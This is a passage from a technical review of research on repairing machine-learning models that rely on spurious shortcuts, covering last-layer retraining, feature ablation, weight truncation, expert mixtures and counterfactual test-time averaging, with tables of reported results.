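| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 90.2 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 80.7 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 71.5 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 58.0 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

With held-out data, the repaired networks roughly match group DRO, except on MultiNLI, where they score three points lower. But this repair used new labels, and almost all of the gain on CivilComments depends on them. The shortcut no longer predicts the label in balanced data, so fitting the regression to these labels moves it towards the core features.

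The new labels alone were not enough to learn the task, though. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained every layer from scratch on the same held-out data, worst-group accuracy was only 35.6% on Waterbirds and 77.8% on CelebA. Most of what the repaired classifiers used must already have been in the weights.

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues used the same procedure in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) to compare what different training methods preserve. If group DRO works by learning better core features, a network trained with it should still outperform an ordinarily trained one after both get a new last layer. On Waterbirds, ordinary training scored 68.8% and group DRO 90.6% with the original last layers, and 91.1% and 90% with new ones. Across six datasets, none of the specialised training methods kept an advantage of more than one or two points. So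 the methods' benefit came mostly from how the last layer weights the features, which can still be changed after training. This is the best evidence against the premise that ordinary training discards what a later fix would need.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, found much the same in domain generalisation, where a network trains on several kinds of images and is then tested on a new kind. They froze the features of an ordinarily trained network and fitted a linear classifier on data that included labelled examples from the new domain, which they call "cheating". This classifier was 10 to 15 points more accurate than the best existing methods. It was usually about as accurate as an entire network trained with the same extra data, though about five points less accurate on a few domains.

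#### How much comes from pretraining

Some of this retained information came from pretraining rather than from the data with the shortcut. Most of the image networks in these experiments had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Izmailov and colleagues fitted only the last layer of such a network, without training its features on Waterbirds. It reached 88.2%, compared with 92.9% for a network whose features were also trained on Waterbirds. With a larger network and more pretraining data, the figures were 94% and 94.3%. Waterbirds is therefore a poor test of whether the core feature survives training on data with a shortcut, because most of the relevant information was already in the network before that training started.

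CelebA is a better example. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network with no ImageNet pretraining reached 85.0% on it after last-layer retraining, while ImageNet features alone gave 73.1%. (On Waterbirds, which has a small training set, the network without pretraining reached only 53.9%.) Rosenfeld and colleagues likewise found that features straight from pretraining did not give good results, so training on the task must have supplied much of what the linear classifier used in their experiments.

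#### When the shortcut is almost perfect

A trained model keeps less usable information about the intended feature as the shortcut gets stronger. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on coloured digits in five classes, each with its own usual colour, and varied how reliably the colour matched the class. Without any correlation, worst-group accuracy was 94.5%. When the colour matched 95% of the time, it was 40.8%, and a new last layer raised it to 91.6%. At 99.5% and 100%, the original network's worst-group accuracy was zero, and a new last layer raised it to 80.4% and 77.3%. The networks that scored zero had therefore kept a lot of usable information about shape, but even with a new last layer their accuracy was 14 to 17 points lower than that of the network trained on uncorrelated data.

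Even these recoveries can overstate what a network learned about the core feature, because a new last layer can use features that arose for another purpose. Kirichenko and colleagues tested for this with images made of two halves. The top half, an easy digit, was the shortcut, and the bottom half was a harder digit, a piece of clothing or a vehicle. They trained control networks on the top halves alone, then fitted a last layer to predict the label from complete images. These controls reached 92.5% with digits, 92.1% with clothing and 61.4% with vehicles. When the shortcut predicted the label perfectly in training, networks trained on complete images clearly beat the controls only on digits, with 99%. Their results were comparable to the controls' on clothing and vehicles, so there is no good evidence that those networks learned anything about the core feature in training. When the shortcut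 matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, the networks trained on complete images beat the controls on all three.

Severe loss is also possible in theory. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) analyses a two-layer convolutional network and proves that, under its assumptions, ordinary training learns the shortcut quickly while the core feature hardly grows from its starting value. If the network started from random weights, a repair after training would have very little of the core feature to use. A pretrained network may already represent the core feature well, so little growth would do less damage. This fits the difference that pretraining makes on Waterbirds.

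### Where networks lose the core feature

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured how much each part of a network contributes to the damage. They divided image networks into six blocks, from input to output, and trained one network on clean data, where the shortcut doesn't predict the label, and one on skewed data, where it almost always does. The damage is the skewed network's extra error on clean test images. They then trained hybrid networks and defined two quantities for the early blocks:

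- Core feature forgetting = error(early blocks skewed, later blocks clean) − error(all blocks clean)
- Spurious feature encoding = error(all blocks skewed) − error(early blocks clean, later blocks skewed)

Forgetting is the error that remains when the later blocks are trained on clean data but the early blocks were trained on skewed data. Encoding is the error that disappears when the early blocks come from the clean network, even though the later blocks are still trained on skewed data.

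Small changes in training can alter what a network learns, so to make the comparison fair, Tsoy and Konstantinov trained each hybrid in parallel with the network that supplied its fixed part. At every step, one network learned from a clean batch and the other from the skewed version of the same images, and the hybrid then received a fresh copy of the shared blocks. The remaining blocks could adapt gradually, with the same optimiser and number of examples as in normal training.

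They applied this to four architectures and three datasets: Waterbirds, CelebA, and CIFAR-10 (small pictures of objects) with a watermark added as the shortcut. The networks started from ImageNet weights, and the skew affected 127 of every 128 images. No single block accounted for the shortcut. The networks encoded it mostly before the last block, earlier for watermarks and later for gender. Between 67% and 88% of the forgetting happened in the last block.

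Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that deep layers forget core features, but their last block is just the final linear layer. If that layer alone is trained on clean data, 67% to 88% of the extra error from skewed training disappears, which is encouraging for repair and agrees with the 2022 results. The other 12% to 33% comes from damage to the features that feed into the layer, which no new linear layer of this kind removed. For example, a ResNet-18 (a fairly small image network) had an error rate of 2.1% on Waterbirds after clean training and 18.2% after skewed training. About 11 of those 16 extra percentage points came from the last layer and about 5 from the earlier ones.

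In the watermark experiments, a stronger skew also damaged the features more. When the skew affected 15 of every 16 images, the earlier layers of a small vision transformer accounted for about 1.9 points of extra error. When it affected 127 of every 128, they accounted for about 2.7 points, although this was a smaller share of the total.

### Suppressing the shortcut inside the model

Training a new last layer replaces the model's mapping from features to labels. A stricter test keeps the original classifier and only suppresses the shortcut. If accuracy recovers, the model must have kept both the core feature and a usable rule for predicting the label from it.

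Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues ran such a test in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses another network's internal activity through many units, with only a few active at once, so that each unit tends to correspond to one recognisable feature. They trained one on the model's activity just before the last layer, using the training images. Then they used annotated validation images to rank the units by how strongly their activity correlated with the presence of the shortcut, set the top 1% to zero, and passed the reconstructed activity to the unchanged last layer.

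One of the datasets contains photographs of skin lesions, where half of the benign examples show a coloured bandage but only 0.5% of the malignant ones do. With 25 annotated images per group, the method raised a ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 33.5% to 74.9%. Retraining the last layer on the same images lowered it to 20.6%, and needed 200 images per group to reach 73.0%. The method still reached 74.3% when every annotated image was benign. These images show what a bandage looks like but not how benign and malignant lesions differ, so the model must have learned that difference in its original training.

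The result depends on the network. With AlexNet, an older and simpler design, the repair raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 20.2% to only 50.3%, even with 200 images per group. A new last layer reached 57.0%, and training on a balanced subset reached 72.1%. AlexNet's final features probably held less of the core feature in a form that either repair could use.

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) studied language models, using actors' names in film reviews as the shortcut. Certain attention heads, the components that move information between the words of a text, focused on the names and pushed the model towards a label before it had processed the whole review. Switching off these heads reduced the effect of the shortcut. This suggests that the model processes the names partly separately from the rest of the review, and can still use the rest when these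 heads are off.

#### Truncating the fine-tuning update

Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, edit the weights themselves and need no training data. Their method applies to a model that someone has fine-tuned from a base model whose weights are also available. For each weight matrix, they compute the change made by fine-tuning and break it down by singular value decomposition:

ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_base = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ.

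Each term in the sum is a matrix that responds to one input direction (vᵢ) and produces output in one direction (uᵢ). The singular value σᵢ gives the term's size. The method keeps the largest terms, drops the rest (the tail), and adds the sum of the kept terms back to the base weights.

They tested three language models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on four classification tasks, and measured the difference in accuracy between majority and minority groups. In all 12 combinations of model and task, truncation narrowed this gap by 23% to 68% and lowered accuracy by less than two points. (The abstract gives a reduction of up to fivefold, but a 68% reduction is about threefold.) The best results kept only 5% to 20% of the terms. Keeping the largest terms worked better than keeping the smallest or a random selection. Low-rank adaptation, which restricts the update to a few terms from the start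 of training, did not narrow the gap in the same way.

Sun and Troitskii propose that the fine-tuned model's response to the shortcut lies mostly in the tail and its response to the task mostly in the large terms. If so, the two are already separate in the weights, and someone repairing the model can isolate the shortcut without knowing what it is. But truncation also moves the model back towards the base model, which never learned the shortcut, and Sun and Troitskii acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from this.

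In one test, every negative film review contained an added marker and no positive review did, so the model could fit the fine-tuning labels from the marker alone. The fine-tuned model was about 51% accurate on balanced data. As truncation removed more of the fine-tuning update, accuracy rose to about 87%, the level of the base model. The update held nothing worth keeping in this test, and all the useful information came from the base weights, an extra resource that a repairer may not have.

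The method also depends partly on labels. Sun and Troitskii used results on labelled, group-balanced data to choose how much to truncate in each case. Someone repairing a model without such data would have to guess, although good settings fall in a narrow range, so a reasonable guess is possible.

### Training that keeps several features

A developer who expects a later shift can train a model to be easier to repair. *Not Eliminate but Aggregate*, by Honda, Oka and colleagues, replaces the last layer of BERT with a mixture of experts, made up of 5 to 15 small classifiers (the experts) and a router that weights them for each input. During training, a penalty discourages the router from giving different inputs the same weights. This is meant to make the experts rely on different features, without anyone having to identify the shortcuts.

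At inference, they discard the router's weights and combine the experts in one of two ways. Uniform weighting averages the experts' probabilities. Argmin weighting is more pessimistic. It takes the lowest probability that any expert gives each label, then picks the label whose lowest probability is highest. A label therefore wins only if no expert gives it a very low probability. Suppose one expert gives two labels probabilities of 95% and 5%, and another gives them 30% and 70%. The lowest probabilities are 30% and 5%, so the first label wins.

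The tests used sentence pairs where the usual shortcuts fail. In HANS, for instance, the two sentences share most of their words even when neither follows from the other. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Test set | BERT | Mixture, router's weights | Uniform | Argmin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS (inference) | 55.2 | 59.4 | 63.6 | 67.2 |
| PAWS (paraphrase) | 36.7 | 34.9 | 47.0 | 55.7 |
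| FEVER Symmetric v1 (fact-checking) | 58.5 | 58.9 | 62.2 | 61.8 |

The mixture with its own router does little better than BERT, and slightly worse on PAWS. Most of the gain comes from recombining the experts afterwards, which requires no labels and no knowledge of the shortcut. So the experts held useful information that the router's weighting had suppressed. The penalty appears to help preserve this information, since argmin weighting reached only 60.7% on HANS when the model was trained without the penalty. The evidence that the experts rely on different features is weaker. The router favoured different experts for some known shortcut phrases in the fact-checking data, but sent several of them to the same expert.

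On data like the training set, argmin weighting lowered accuracy from 84.4% to 81.0% for inference and from 91.4% to 83.8% for paraphrases, because the shortcuts are still good evidence there. Without argmin weighting, the mixture was as accurate as BERT on such data. A developer can therefore deploy it with the router and switch to argmin weighting only when the shortcuts stop working.

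## Averaging a frozen model over edited inputs

Honda and colleagues had to train their mixture of experts specially before they could recombine its answers. With an ordinary frozen model, one can instead combine its answers to different versions of the same input. Matton and colleagues do this in the repair mentioned earlier, which they call counterfactual test-time augmentation, and state exactly when it equals the best shortcut-invariant predictor.

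### The predictor to aim for

The method assumes the family of shifts described earlier, in which only the relation between the shortcut S and the label Y can change. It also assumes that the label affects the text only through the core content X_Y, and that X_Y and S are independent given the label. The text must contain enough information to recover both X_Y and S, but the method does not require anyone to know how to extract them.

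This causal model and its family of shifts come from Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*. They prove that the best shortcut-invariant predictor is

f*(x) = P(Y = 1 | X_Y).

The proof uses the one distribution in the family where the shortcut and the label are independent. The shortcut is useless there, so no predictor has a lower expected loss than f*. f* is also shortcut-invariant, because the joint distribution of label and core content is the same across the family. No other shortcut-invariant predictor does better than f* on that distribution, and therefore none does better on any other distribution in the family.

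A similar argument shows that f* has the lowest worst-case loss over the family. Any predictor's worst loss over the family is at least its loss on that one distribution, which is at least the loss of f*. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) states this result for accuracy.

Both groups reach f* by training. Makar and colleagues weight each training example by P(y)P(s)/P(y, s) and add a penalty that makes the estimate less noisy. In the two-feature example, a training example gets a weight of 0.25/0.45, or about 0.56, if S agrees with the label, and 0.25/0.05, or 5, if it doesn't. The two kinds of training example then have equal total weight, so S no longer predicts the label. Feder and colleagues use counterfactual data augmentation.

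### The weighted average

Given a text x and a shortcut value s, an editor, usually a second language model, returns a version x_s that has this shortcut value and the same core content. Every edited text must also be one that could have occurred in training. If m(x) is the probability that the frozen model gives to label 1, the repaired prediction is

f_w(x) = Σ_s w_s(x) · m(x_s),

where the weights w_s(x) are non-negative and sum to 1. The model sees the same set of versions whichever shortcut value the original text had. The prediction is therefore shortcut-invariant as long as the weights depend only on the core content.

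To find the best weights, Matton and colleagues assume that the frozen model is perfectly trained, so that m(x) is the true probability of label 1 given x in the training distribution. Since the label affects the text only through X_Y, the model's answer to an edited text is

m(x_s) = P(Y = 1 | X_Y, S = s).

By the law of total probability,

Σ_s P(S = s | X_Y) · P(Y = 1 | X_Y, S = s) = P(Y = 1 | X_Y) = f*(x).

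The optimal weight for each version is therefore the probability, in training, of its shortcut value given the core content.

In the two-feature example, suppose C points to label 1. The model outputs 0.973 for the version where S also points to label 1 and 0.308 for the version where S points to label 0. Averaging them with equal weights gives 0.640. In training, S points to label 1 in 74% of the inputs where C does (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), so the optimal weights are 0.74 and 0.26. They give 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.80, which is exactly how often C is right.

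| C points to | Answer with S at 1 | Answer with S at 0 | Equal weights | Optimal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.973 | 0.308 | 0.640 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0.692 | 0.027 | 0.360 | 0.20 |

### Why the weights are hard to find

The trained model and unlabelled test data do not in general determine the optimal weights. In the two-feature example, a different training distribution would have produced a model with exactly the same answers.

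Suppose that 39% of examples have label 1, instead of 50%. The probability of label 1 is 2/3 when C points to it and 1/9 when C doesn't. S points to label 1 in 79% of examples with label 1 and 4% of examples with label 0, so it multiplies the odds of label 1 by 18 when it points to that label and by 2/9 when it doesn't. If both features point to label 1, the odds are 2 × 18 = 36 to 1. If only C does, they are 2 × 2/9, or 4 to 9. The odds in these and the other two cases are the same as in the original example.

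Unlabelled inputs may not help distinguish the two accounts. If S is unrelated to the label at test time and takes each value half the time, all four combinations of C and S are equally common under both accounts. But when C points to label 1, the correct prediction is 0.80 under the first account and 0.67 under the second.

Knowing the share of each label would be enough to answer the question here. The earlier calculation, which took the midpoint of the model's log-odds as the contribution of S, relied on similar knowledge because it assumed that the example is symmetric between the two labels. This information can't be recovered from the model's answers alone, so the premise that training loses something relevant holds for anyone who has only those answers and wants correct probabilities.

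### Weights from token likelihoods

Language models can supply the missing information in another way. Besides answering questions, a language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the tokens before it, and the product of these is the likelihood of the whole text. A model that has learned from biographies in which most attorneys are men should find a text about an attorney more likely when the attorney is a man. Matton and colleagues make each version's weight proportional to its likelihood, and prove that this gives the optimal weights under two assumptions:

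1. The model's likelihood for a text equals the text's probability in the training distribution.
2. The probabilities of the edited versions differ only because of the shortcut value. Any differences in length, fluency or phrasing do not favour one version over another.

The proof splits the probability of an edited text into two factors:

P(X = x_s) = P(X = x_s | X_Y, S = s) · P(X_Y, S = s).

The first factor is the probability of this particular wording. The second assumption makes it the same for every version, so it cancels when we scale the weights to sum to 1. This leaves P(S = s | X_Y), the optimal weight.

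In the example, the two versions with C pointing to label 1 have probabilities of 0.37 and 0.13, which give weights of 0.74 and 0.26. Under the alternative training distribution, the probabilities would be 0.27 and 0.23, and the average would be 0.67, the correct value. The likelihoods thus differ between the two training distributions even though the model's answers are the same.

This result contradicts the claim that deployment-time methods cannot equal training-time ones, at least under these assumptions. If the weights give the right answers and the right likelihoods, they contain everything relevant to f*, even if they are not sufficient for everything in the training data. A repairer who can get the answers but not the likelihoods is still in the previous case.

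The second assumption is easily violated, because a single odd word can change the likelihood of a text by a large factor. Suppose the editor's wording makes every version with S = 1 twenty times less likely than it should be. The averages in the example then fall from 0.80 and 0.20 to 0.39 and 0.04. Both are below 0.5, so the repaired model always predicts label 0, and its accuracy drops from 80% to 50%.

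### Fixed weights

A repairer who doesn't trust the likelihoods can use the same weights for every input. Matton and colleagues show that this loses less than one might expect. Because core content and shortcut are independent given the label, the model's log-odds for an edited text are a sum of two terms:

log-odds of m(x_s) = log-odds of f*(x) + λ(s), where λ(s) = log [P(S = s | Y = 1) / P(S = s | Y = 0)].

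The shortcut adds the same amount for every text. Each of the model's outputs therefore increases with f*(x), and so does any average of them with fixed weights. The repaired predictor thus ranks inputs in the same order as f* and has the same AUC, however the shortcut behaves at test time.

Its probabilities are usually wrong, though. In the example, equal weights give 0.64 where the correct figure is 0.80, and 0.36 where it is 0.20. A decision threshold of 0.5 still gives 80% accuracy here, but it wouldn't if one shortcut value pushed the average up more than the other pushed it down. (Averaging the two log-odds instead of the probabilities gives exactly 0.80, but only because the example is symmetric. It would also give 0.80 under the alternative distribution, where the correct figure is 0.67.)

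Another fixed choice is to put all the weight on a neutral version of the input, such as a biography with no sign of gender. *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (2023) describes a method like this, where a language model first rewrites its input to keep only the relevant parts and then answers from the rewritten text. Matton and colleagues treat its use against sycophancy, where the rewrite removes the user's opinion, as a special case of neutral editing.

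### Out-of-context prompting

*Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models* (Cotta and Maddison, 2024) introduced out-of-context prompting, an earlier method that comes close to averaging with equal weights. A single language model rewrites the input to hide the shortcut, rewrites the result to insert a shortcut value chosen at random, and then predicts the label. The user usually repeats these steps three times and takes the majority answer.

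Cotta and Maddison aim for stratified invariance, which means that among inputs sharing a chosen attribute, often the true label, changing the shortcut should not change the distribution of predictions. They prove that random replacement achieves this if the input and the attribute together determine the shortcut, and if the rewriter produces texts with the same probabilities as the real process would. They call the second condition their strongest assumption, because training data rarely contain two versions of the same text that differ only in the shortcut. The true label is usually unknown at deployment, so the method often uses the model's own guess, and the guarantee then applies only among inputs with the same guess.

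Cotta and Maddison tested three language models on real-world tasks such as recognising toxic comments and predicting occupations. Their method reduced bias relative to an ordinary prompt in 23 of 27 combinations of task and model. Other prompts told the model to avoid bias or to reason step by step, and the best of these reduced bias in only 14. The F1 score, a measure of predictive performance that runs from 0 to 1, changed by no more than 0.05 on average. This is good evidence that editing works better than asking a model to be fair, but they did not work out which average of the edited predictions is best.

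### Choosing between the two kinds of weights

Likelihood weights can be exactly right or badly wrong, while equal weights are safe but poorly calibrated. Matton and colleagues therefore propose Select-CTTA, which runs three checks on a test batch and uses likelihood weights only if all three pass:

1. Shortcut strength. For each pair of shortcut values, the repairer measures how far the model's log-odds move, on average, when the shortcut changes from one to the other. If the largest such shift is below 0.5, the choice of weights hardly matters and equal weights will do.
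2. Weight collapse. If the median weight on one version is above 0.8, the likelihoods probably favour that version for reasons unrelated to the core content.
3. Alignment. The weight on the version that favours label 1 should be higher for texts whose core content points to label 1. The repairer ranks the texts by this weight and by the model's average log-odds across versions, and requires a correlation of at least 0.5 between the two rankings.

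The two-feature example passes all three checks. The shift is 4.39, the optimal weights never exceed 0.74, and the weight on the version with S at 1 is higher when C also points to label 1. The twentyfold error described above would fail the second, but a smaller error could pass it.

Matton and colleagues fixed the thresholds before running any tests and recommend strict ones. If the theory holds, an unnecessary fallback to equal weights harms only calibration, whereas accepting bad likelihood weights can also harm the ranking. The checks use the test batch only to choose between two sets of weights, not to learn how the shortcut now relates to the label.

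### Experiments with a reversed shortcut

Matton and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. In the first, a model classifies solutions to mathematics problems as correct or incorrect, and the shortcut is a final sentence in which the user says the solution is correct, says it is incorrect or expresses uncertainty. In the second, a model classifies biographies as those of attorneys or paralegals, and the shortcut is gender. They fine-tuned six language models, with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, on data where the shortcut had a strength of 0.95. For example, 95% of the attorneys and 5% of the paralegals were men. At test time they reversed the relation between the shortcut and the label.

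They fine-tuned each model in two ways, either to predict the input text as well as the label ("all tokens") or to predict just the label ("label only"). As a reference, they fine-tuned the same models on data in which the shortcut did not predict the label.

The table gives AUC, then expected calibration error, both averaged over the six models. The calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, so lower is better. An AUC below 0.5 means that the model ranks a positive input below a negative one more often than not.

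| Method | Maths, all tokens | Maths, label only | Occupation, all tokens | Occupation, label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.062 / 0.894 | 0.077 / 0.893 | 0.271 / 0.572 | 0.378 / 0.506 |
| Equal weights | 0.700 / 0.153 | 0.676 / 0.155 | 0.913 / 0.176 | 0.945 / 0.151 |
| Likelihood weights | 0.745 / 0.141 | 0.654 / 0.315 | 0.930 / 0.051 | 0.814 / 0.229 |
| Select-CTTA | 0.725 / 0.152 | 0.676 / 0.155 | 0.930 / 0.051 | 0.945 / 0.151 |
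| Balanced training | 0.688 / 0.132 | 0.791 / 0.066 | 0.938 / 0.067 | 0.945 / 0.078 |

On occupations, Select-CTTA almost matches balanced training in AUC. Its calibration is slightly better after all-token training and clearly worse after label-only training. Likelihood weights do well only after all-token training, as the theory predicts, because a model that never learned to predict the biased texts can't be expected to assign them the right likelihoods. Select-CTTA chose equal weights for every label-only model, although its checks don't use information about how a model was trained.

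In the two mathematics columns, the frozen model outperforms balanced training only after all-token training, where likelihood weights reach an AUC of 0.745, compared with 0.688 for balanced training. After label-only training, the best frozen-model result is 0.676, far below the 0.791 of balanced training.

#### Where the repair did better

Matton and colleagues suggest that the repaired model scored higher because it draws on two sources of information about the label, the model's answers and the likelihood weights. The weights carry information about the label because a model that has learned a strong shortcut assigns a higher likelihood to a text when the shortcut agrees with the label that the core content suggests. Each source may be less accurate than the answers of a model with balanced training, but combining them can still give a better result if they make different errors.

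They present this as a hypothesis, but their other results fit it. In models trained with no correlation between shortcut and label, likelihood weights and equal weights gave the same AUC, 0.724. With likelihood weights, the AUC was 0.007 higher than with equal weights at a shortcut strength of 0.75, and 0.045 higher at 0.95. The advantage should grow in this way if the likelihoods carry information about the label because of the shortcut.

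Independent evidence also suggests that predicting the whole input teaches a model more about core features. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trained models to predict the input given each label, then chose the label that made the input most likely. Such a model keeps learning after it finds the shortcut because it still has to predict the rest of the input. On CivilComments, its worst-group accuracy was 61.4%, compared with 53.3% for an ordinary classifier, but its accuracy on data like the training set was about 11 points lower.

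The higher score is consistent with the information-theoretic bound, which assumes that the training-time learner uses its information optimally. That assumption fails here. The mathematics edits only replace one fixed sentence with another, so the editor needed to know only what the shortcut is, and whoever balanced the training data needed to know that too. Part of the gap disappears if the developer also averages over edits, which raised the AUC of a model trained without the correlation from 0.706 to 0.724. A developer could do better by balancing the data and training on the label only, which gave the best AUC in the mathematics columns. The result is therefore weak evidence that deployment-time methods can beat training-time ones in practice.

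#### Where the repair fell short

According to the theory, equal weights should give the best possible AUC, so the weights can't explain the gap between 0.676 and 0.791. Since the mathematics edits are exact, the likely cause is that the model's answers are not the true training probabilities the theory assumes.

The strength of the shortcut seems to matter. With label-only training at a strength of 0.75, equal weights reached 0.796, slightly above the 0.790 of balanced training. At 0.95, the models had apparently lost much of their ability to judge the mathematics, or had never acquired it. This supports the premise that training loses relevant information, and agrees with the coloured-digit experiments, where a stronger shortcut left less for a repair to use. The pattern is less clear for occupations, where the same method scored 0.886 at 0.75 and 0.945 at 0.95. Matton and colleagues trained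 each model only once per setting, so some of this variation may be chance.

On the mathematics task, equal weights gave an accuracy of only 52% in both training settings, which is barely better than guessing and a weakness that AUC does not reflect. The three opinions explain much of this. In training, a correct solution was 19 times as likely as an incorrect one to come with the opinion "correct", and the ratio was the same for "unsure". Two of the three versions therefore push the model strongly towards "correct", and in theory the average stays above 0.5 unless the true probability is below about 13%. Using only the "unsure" version does not help, because that opinion was far from neutral in training, and that version's calibration error was about 0.45. Likelihood weights raised accuracy to 62% after all-token training.

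#### Other conditions

When the shortcut still held at test time, the repair reduced performance. After all-token training, likelihood weights lowered AUC from 0.961 to 0.745 on mathematics and from 0.988 to 0.921 on occupations. Balanced training, which also removes the shortcut's influence, reduced performance too.

Matton and colleagues also tested the six models without any fine-tuning. On mathematics, the AUC was 0.113 without repair, 0.552 with out-of-context prompting and 0.609 with equal weights. On occupations, it was 0.762, 0.777 and 0.792, in the same order. Equal weights had a slight advantage in this comparison, because the small models edited their own inputs for out-of-context prompting, while Claude Opus, a much stronger model, made the occupation edits for equal weights.

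One alternative that doesn't require editing the test inputs did surprisingly well on occupations. Matton and colleagues adapted an existing calibration method by writing ten short biographies with no information about the person's work, each in a male and a female version, and measuring the model's answers. Correcting for these answers raised the AUC from 0.271 to 0.933 after all-token training. On mathematics, a similar correction reached an AUC of only 0.111.

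### When the shortcut is unknown

The procedure has no safeguard against misidentifying the shortcut. In the two-feature example, suppose someone mistakes C, the core feature, for the shortcut and edits it instead of S. When S points to label 1, the model's probabilities of label 1 for the two versions are 0.973 and 0.692. Averaging them with weights of 0.74 and 0.26 gives 0.90, which is the probability of label 1 given S in training. The repair has removed the influence of C, and the resulting predictor is right 10% of the time at test.

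Automatic discovery solves only part of the problem. In Ravuru and Srivastava's system, a language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns that might be shortcuts. A repairer could do this with a test batch. But the system then keeps only patterns that are statistically associated with a label, first in one part of the training data and then in another, and this requires labels. A repairer without labels could instead edit out each pattern and check whether the model's answer changes. This would show which features the model uses, but removing a core feature also changes the answer, so someone still has to judge which features should matter.

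### When the edits are imperfect

*Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction* (2022) points out that defining invariance by expected loss avoids the difficult task of determining what an input would have looked like with a different sensitive attribute. A repair based on editing requires doing this for every input.

Edits also change more than the shortcut. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions and found that a language model changed its answer 14.9% of the time, compared with 14.1% when they paraphrased one sentence instead. A changed answer after a single edit is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut. The first check in Select-CTTA is less vulnerable to this because it averages shifts in a consistent direction, so random effects of wording tend to cancel. Real shortcuts do show up in such averages. When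 Yang and colleagues changed biographies of professors and nurses from male to female, the log-odds of "professor" fell by about 0.5, roughly the threshold of that check.

Systematic side effects are more harmful than random ones. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied models that score text quality. The language model they used as an editor nearly always corrected typos, even when told to change nothing else. Comparing an original text with its edited version then mixes the effect of the intended change with the effect of better spelling. The same thing could happen here if a repairer keeps the original as one version and edits only the other. The cleaner text would get a higher likelihood and too much weight. The weights would then depend on the original's shortcut value, so the prediction would no longer be shortcut-invariant.

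Reber and colleagues solve this by editing twice, changing the attribute and then changing it back, so that both versions have passed through the editor. They prove that the editor's side effects cancel on average if those effects simply add to the score and do not depend on the direction of the edit. Likelihood weights are not a simple sum of this kind, so the proof doesn't apply directly, but a second edit would still remove the most obvious difference between the versions.

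The editor seems to have done little damage in Matton and colleagues' experiments. With perfect edits, the repaired predictions would not depend on a test text's original shortcut value. On mathematics, where the edits are exact, the results were identical however the shortcut related to the label at test time. On occupations, the AUC of likelihood weights after all-token training varied only from 0.921 to 0.930. But the conditions were favourable, because gender in a short biography is easy to edit, a second model checked every rewrite, and some of the training texts came from the same editing process.

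Other shortcuts are much harder to edit. Feder and colleagues consider clinical notes, where the shortcut is the doctor's or nurse's writing style. If one doctor always records blood pressure and another rarely does, an editor that imitates the first doctor may invent a reading and so change the medical content. To avoid this, they give the editor more data from the patient's record, such as the actual blood pressure. They note that such data may be available during training but not at deployment, in which case the developer can make better edits than the repairer.

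## What the test data reveal

When a model is trained on clinical notes, its developer may have data that someone repairing it at deployment lacks. But a test batch can also provide information that the training data cannot, by showing that a shortcut has changed. This challenges the premise that deployment adds no new information.

### Two causal models with one training distribution

The training data in the two-feature example contain nothing that identifies S as the shortcut. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that this problem is general. They treat the label's direct causes as the stable features, because the label's probability given those causes stays the same when other parts of the system change.

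Their example pools data from two equally large environments. It has two binary features, X₁ and X₂, which match the label 75% and 85% of the time, with independent errors. At least two processes could have produced these data:

- X₁ is stable and matches the label 75% of the time in both environments. X₂ matches it 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other.
- X₂ is stable and matches the label 85% of the time in both environments. X₁ matches it 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other.

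The pooled distribution is identical in the two cases, so no algorithm can distinguish them, however many examples it has. Lin and colleagues' theorem extends this to any training distribution of the kind they consider. Some other process always yields the same distribution but has at least one of the original shortcuts among its stable features. Alavi adds that two such models can disagree on every group in which a shortcut has flipped, not just on a few unusual inputs.

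Lin and colleagues also tested this on two versions of the coloured-digits task. Shape is the stable feature in one version and colour in the other. In the test data, the unstable feature matches the label only 10% of the time. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Shape is stable | Colour is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL, which guesses the environments | 67.2 | 17.8 |
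| Invariance penalty with known environments | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| Training on the stable feature alone | 72.1 | 85.0 |

EIIL uses an ordinarily trained model to divide the data into environments, then looks for features that are stable across them. This works if the first model relied on the shortcut. When colour is stable, the first model relies on the stable feature instead, and EIIL discards it.

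Only the invariance penalty does well on both versions without the stable feature being specified, and it requires a label for the environment each example came from. Ordinary training pools the environments and ignores these labels. A developer who recorded them may therefore be able to identify the stable feature when a repairer with only the finished model cannot. Lin and colleagues show that a variable such as time or location can sometimes replace the labels. If nobody recorded labels or such a variable, the developer knows no more than the repairer about which feature is stable.

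### What a test batch adds

Suppose a repairer knows that C is the core feature and that it still matches the label 80% of the time. Let c and s be the shares of test inputs in which C and S match the label. The two features agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the share in which they agree is

a = c·s + (1 − c)(1 − s).

C and S agree on 74% of the training inputs but only 26% of the test inputs. Setting c to 0.8 gives

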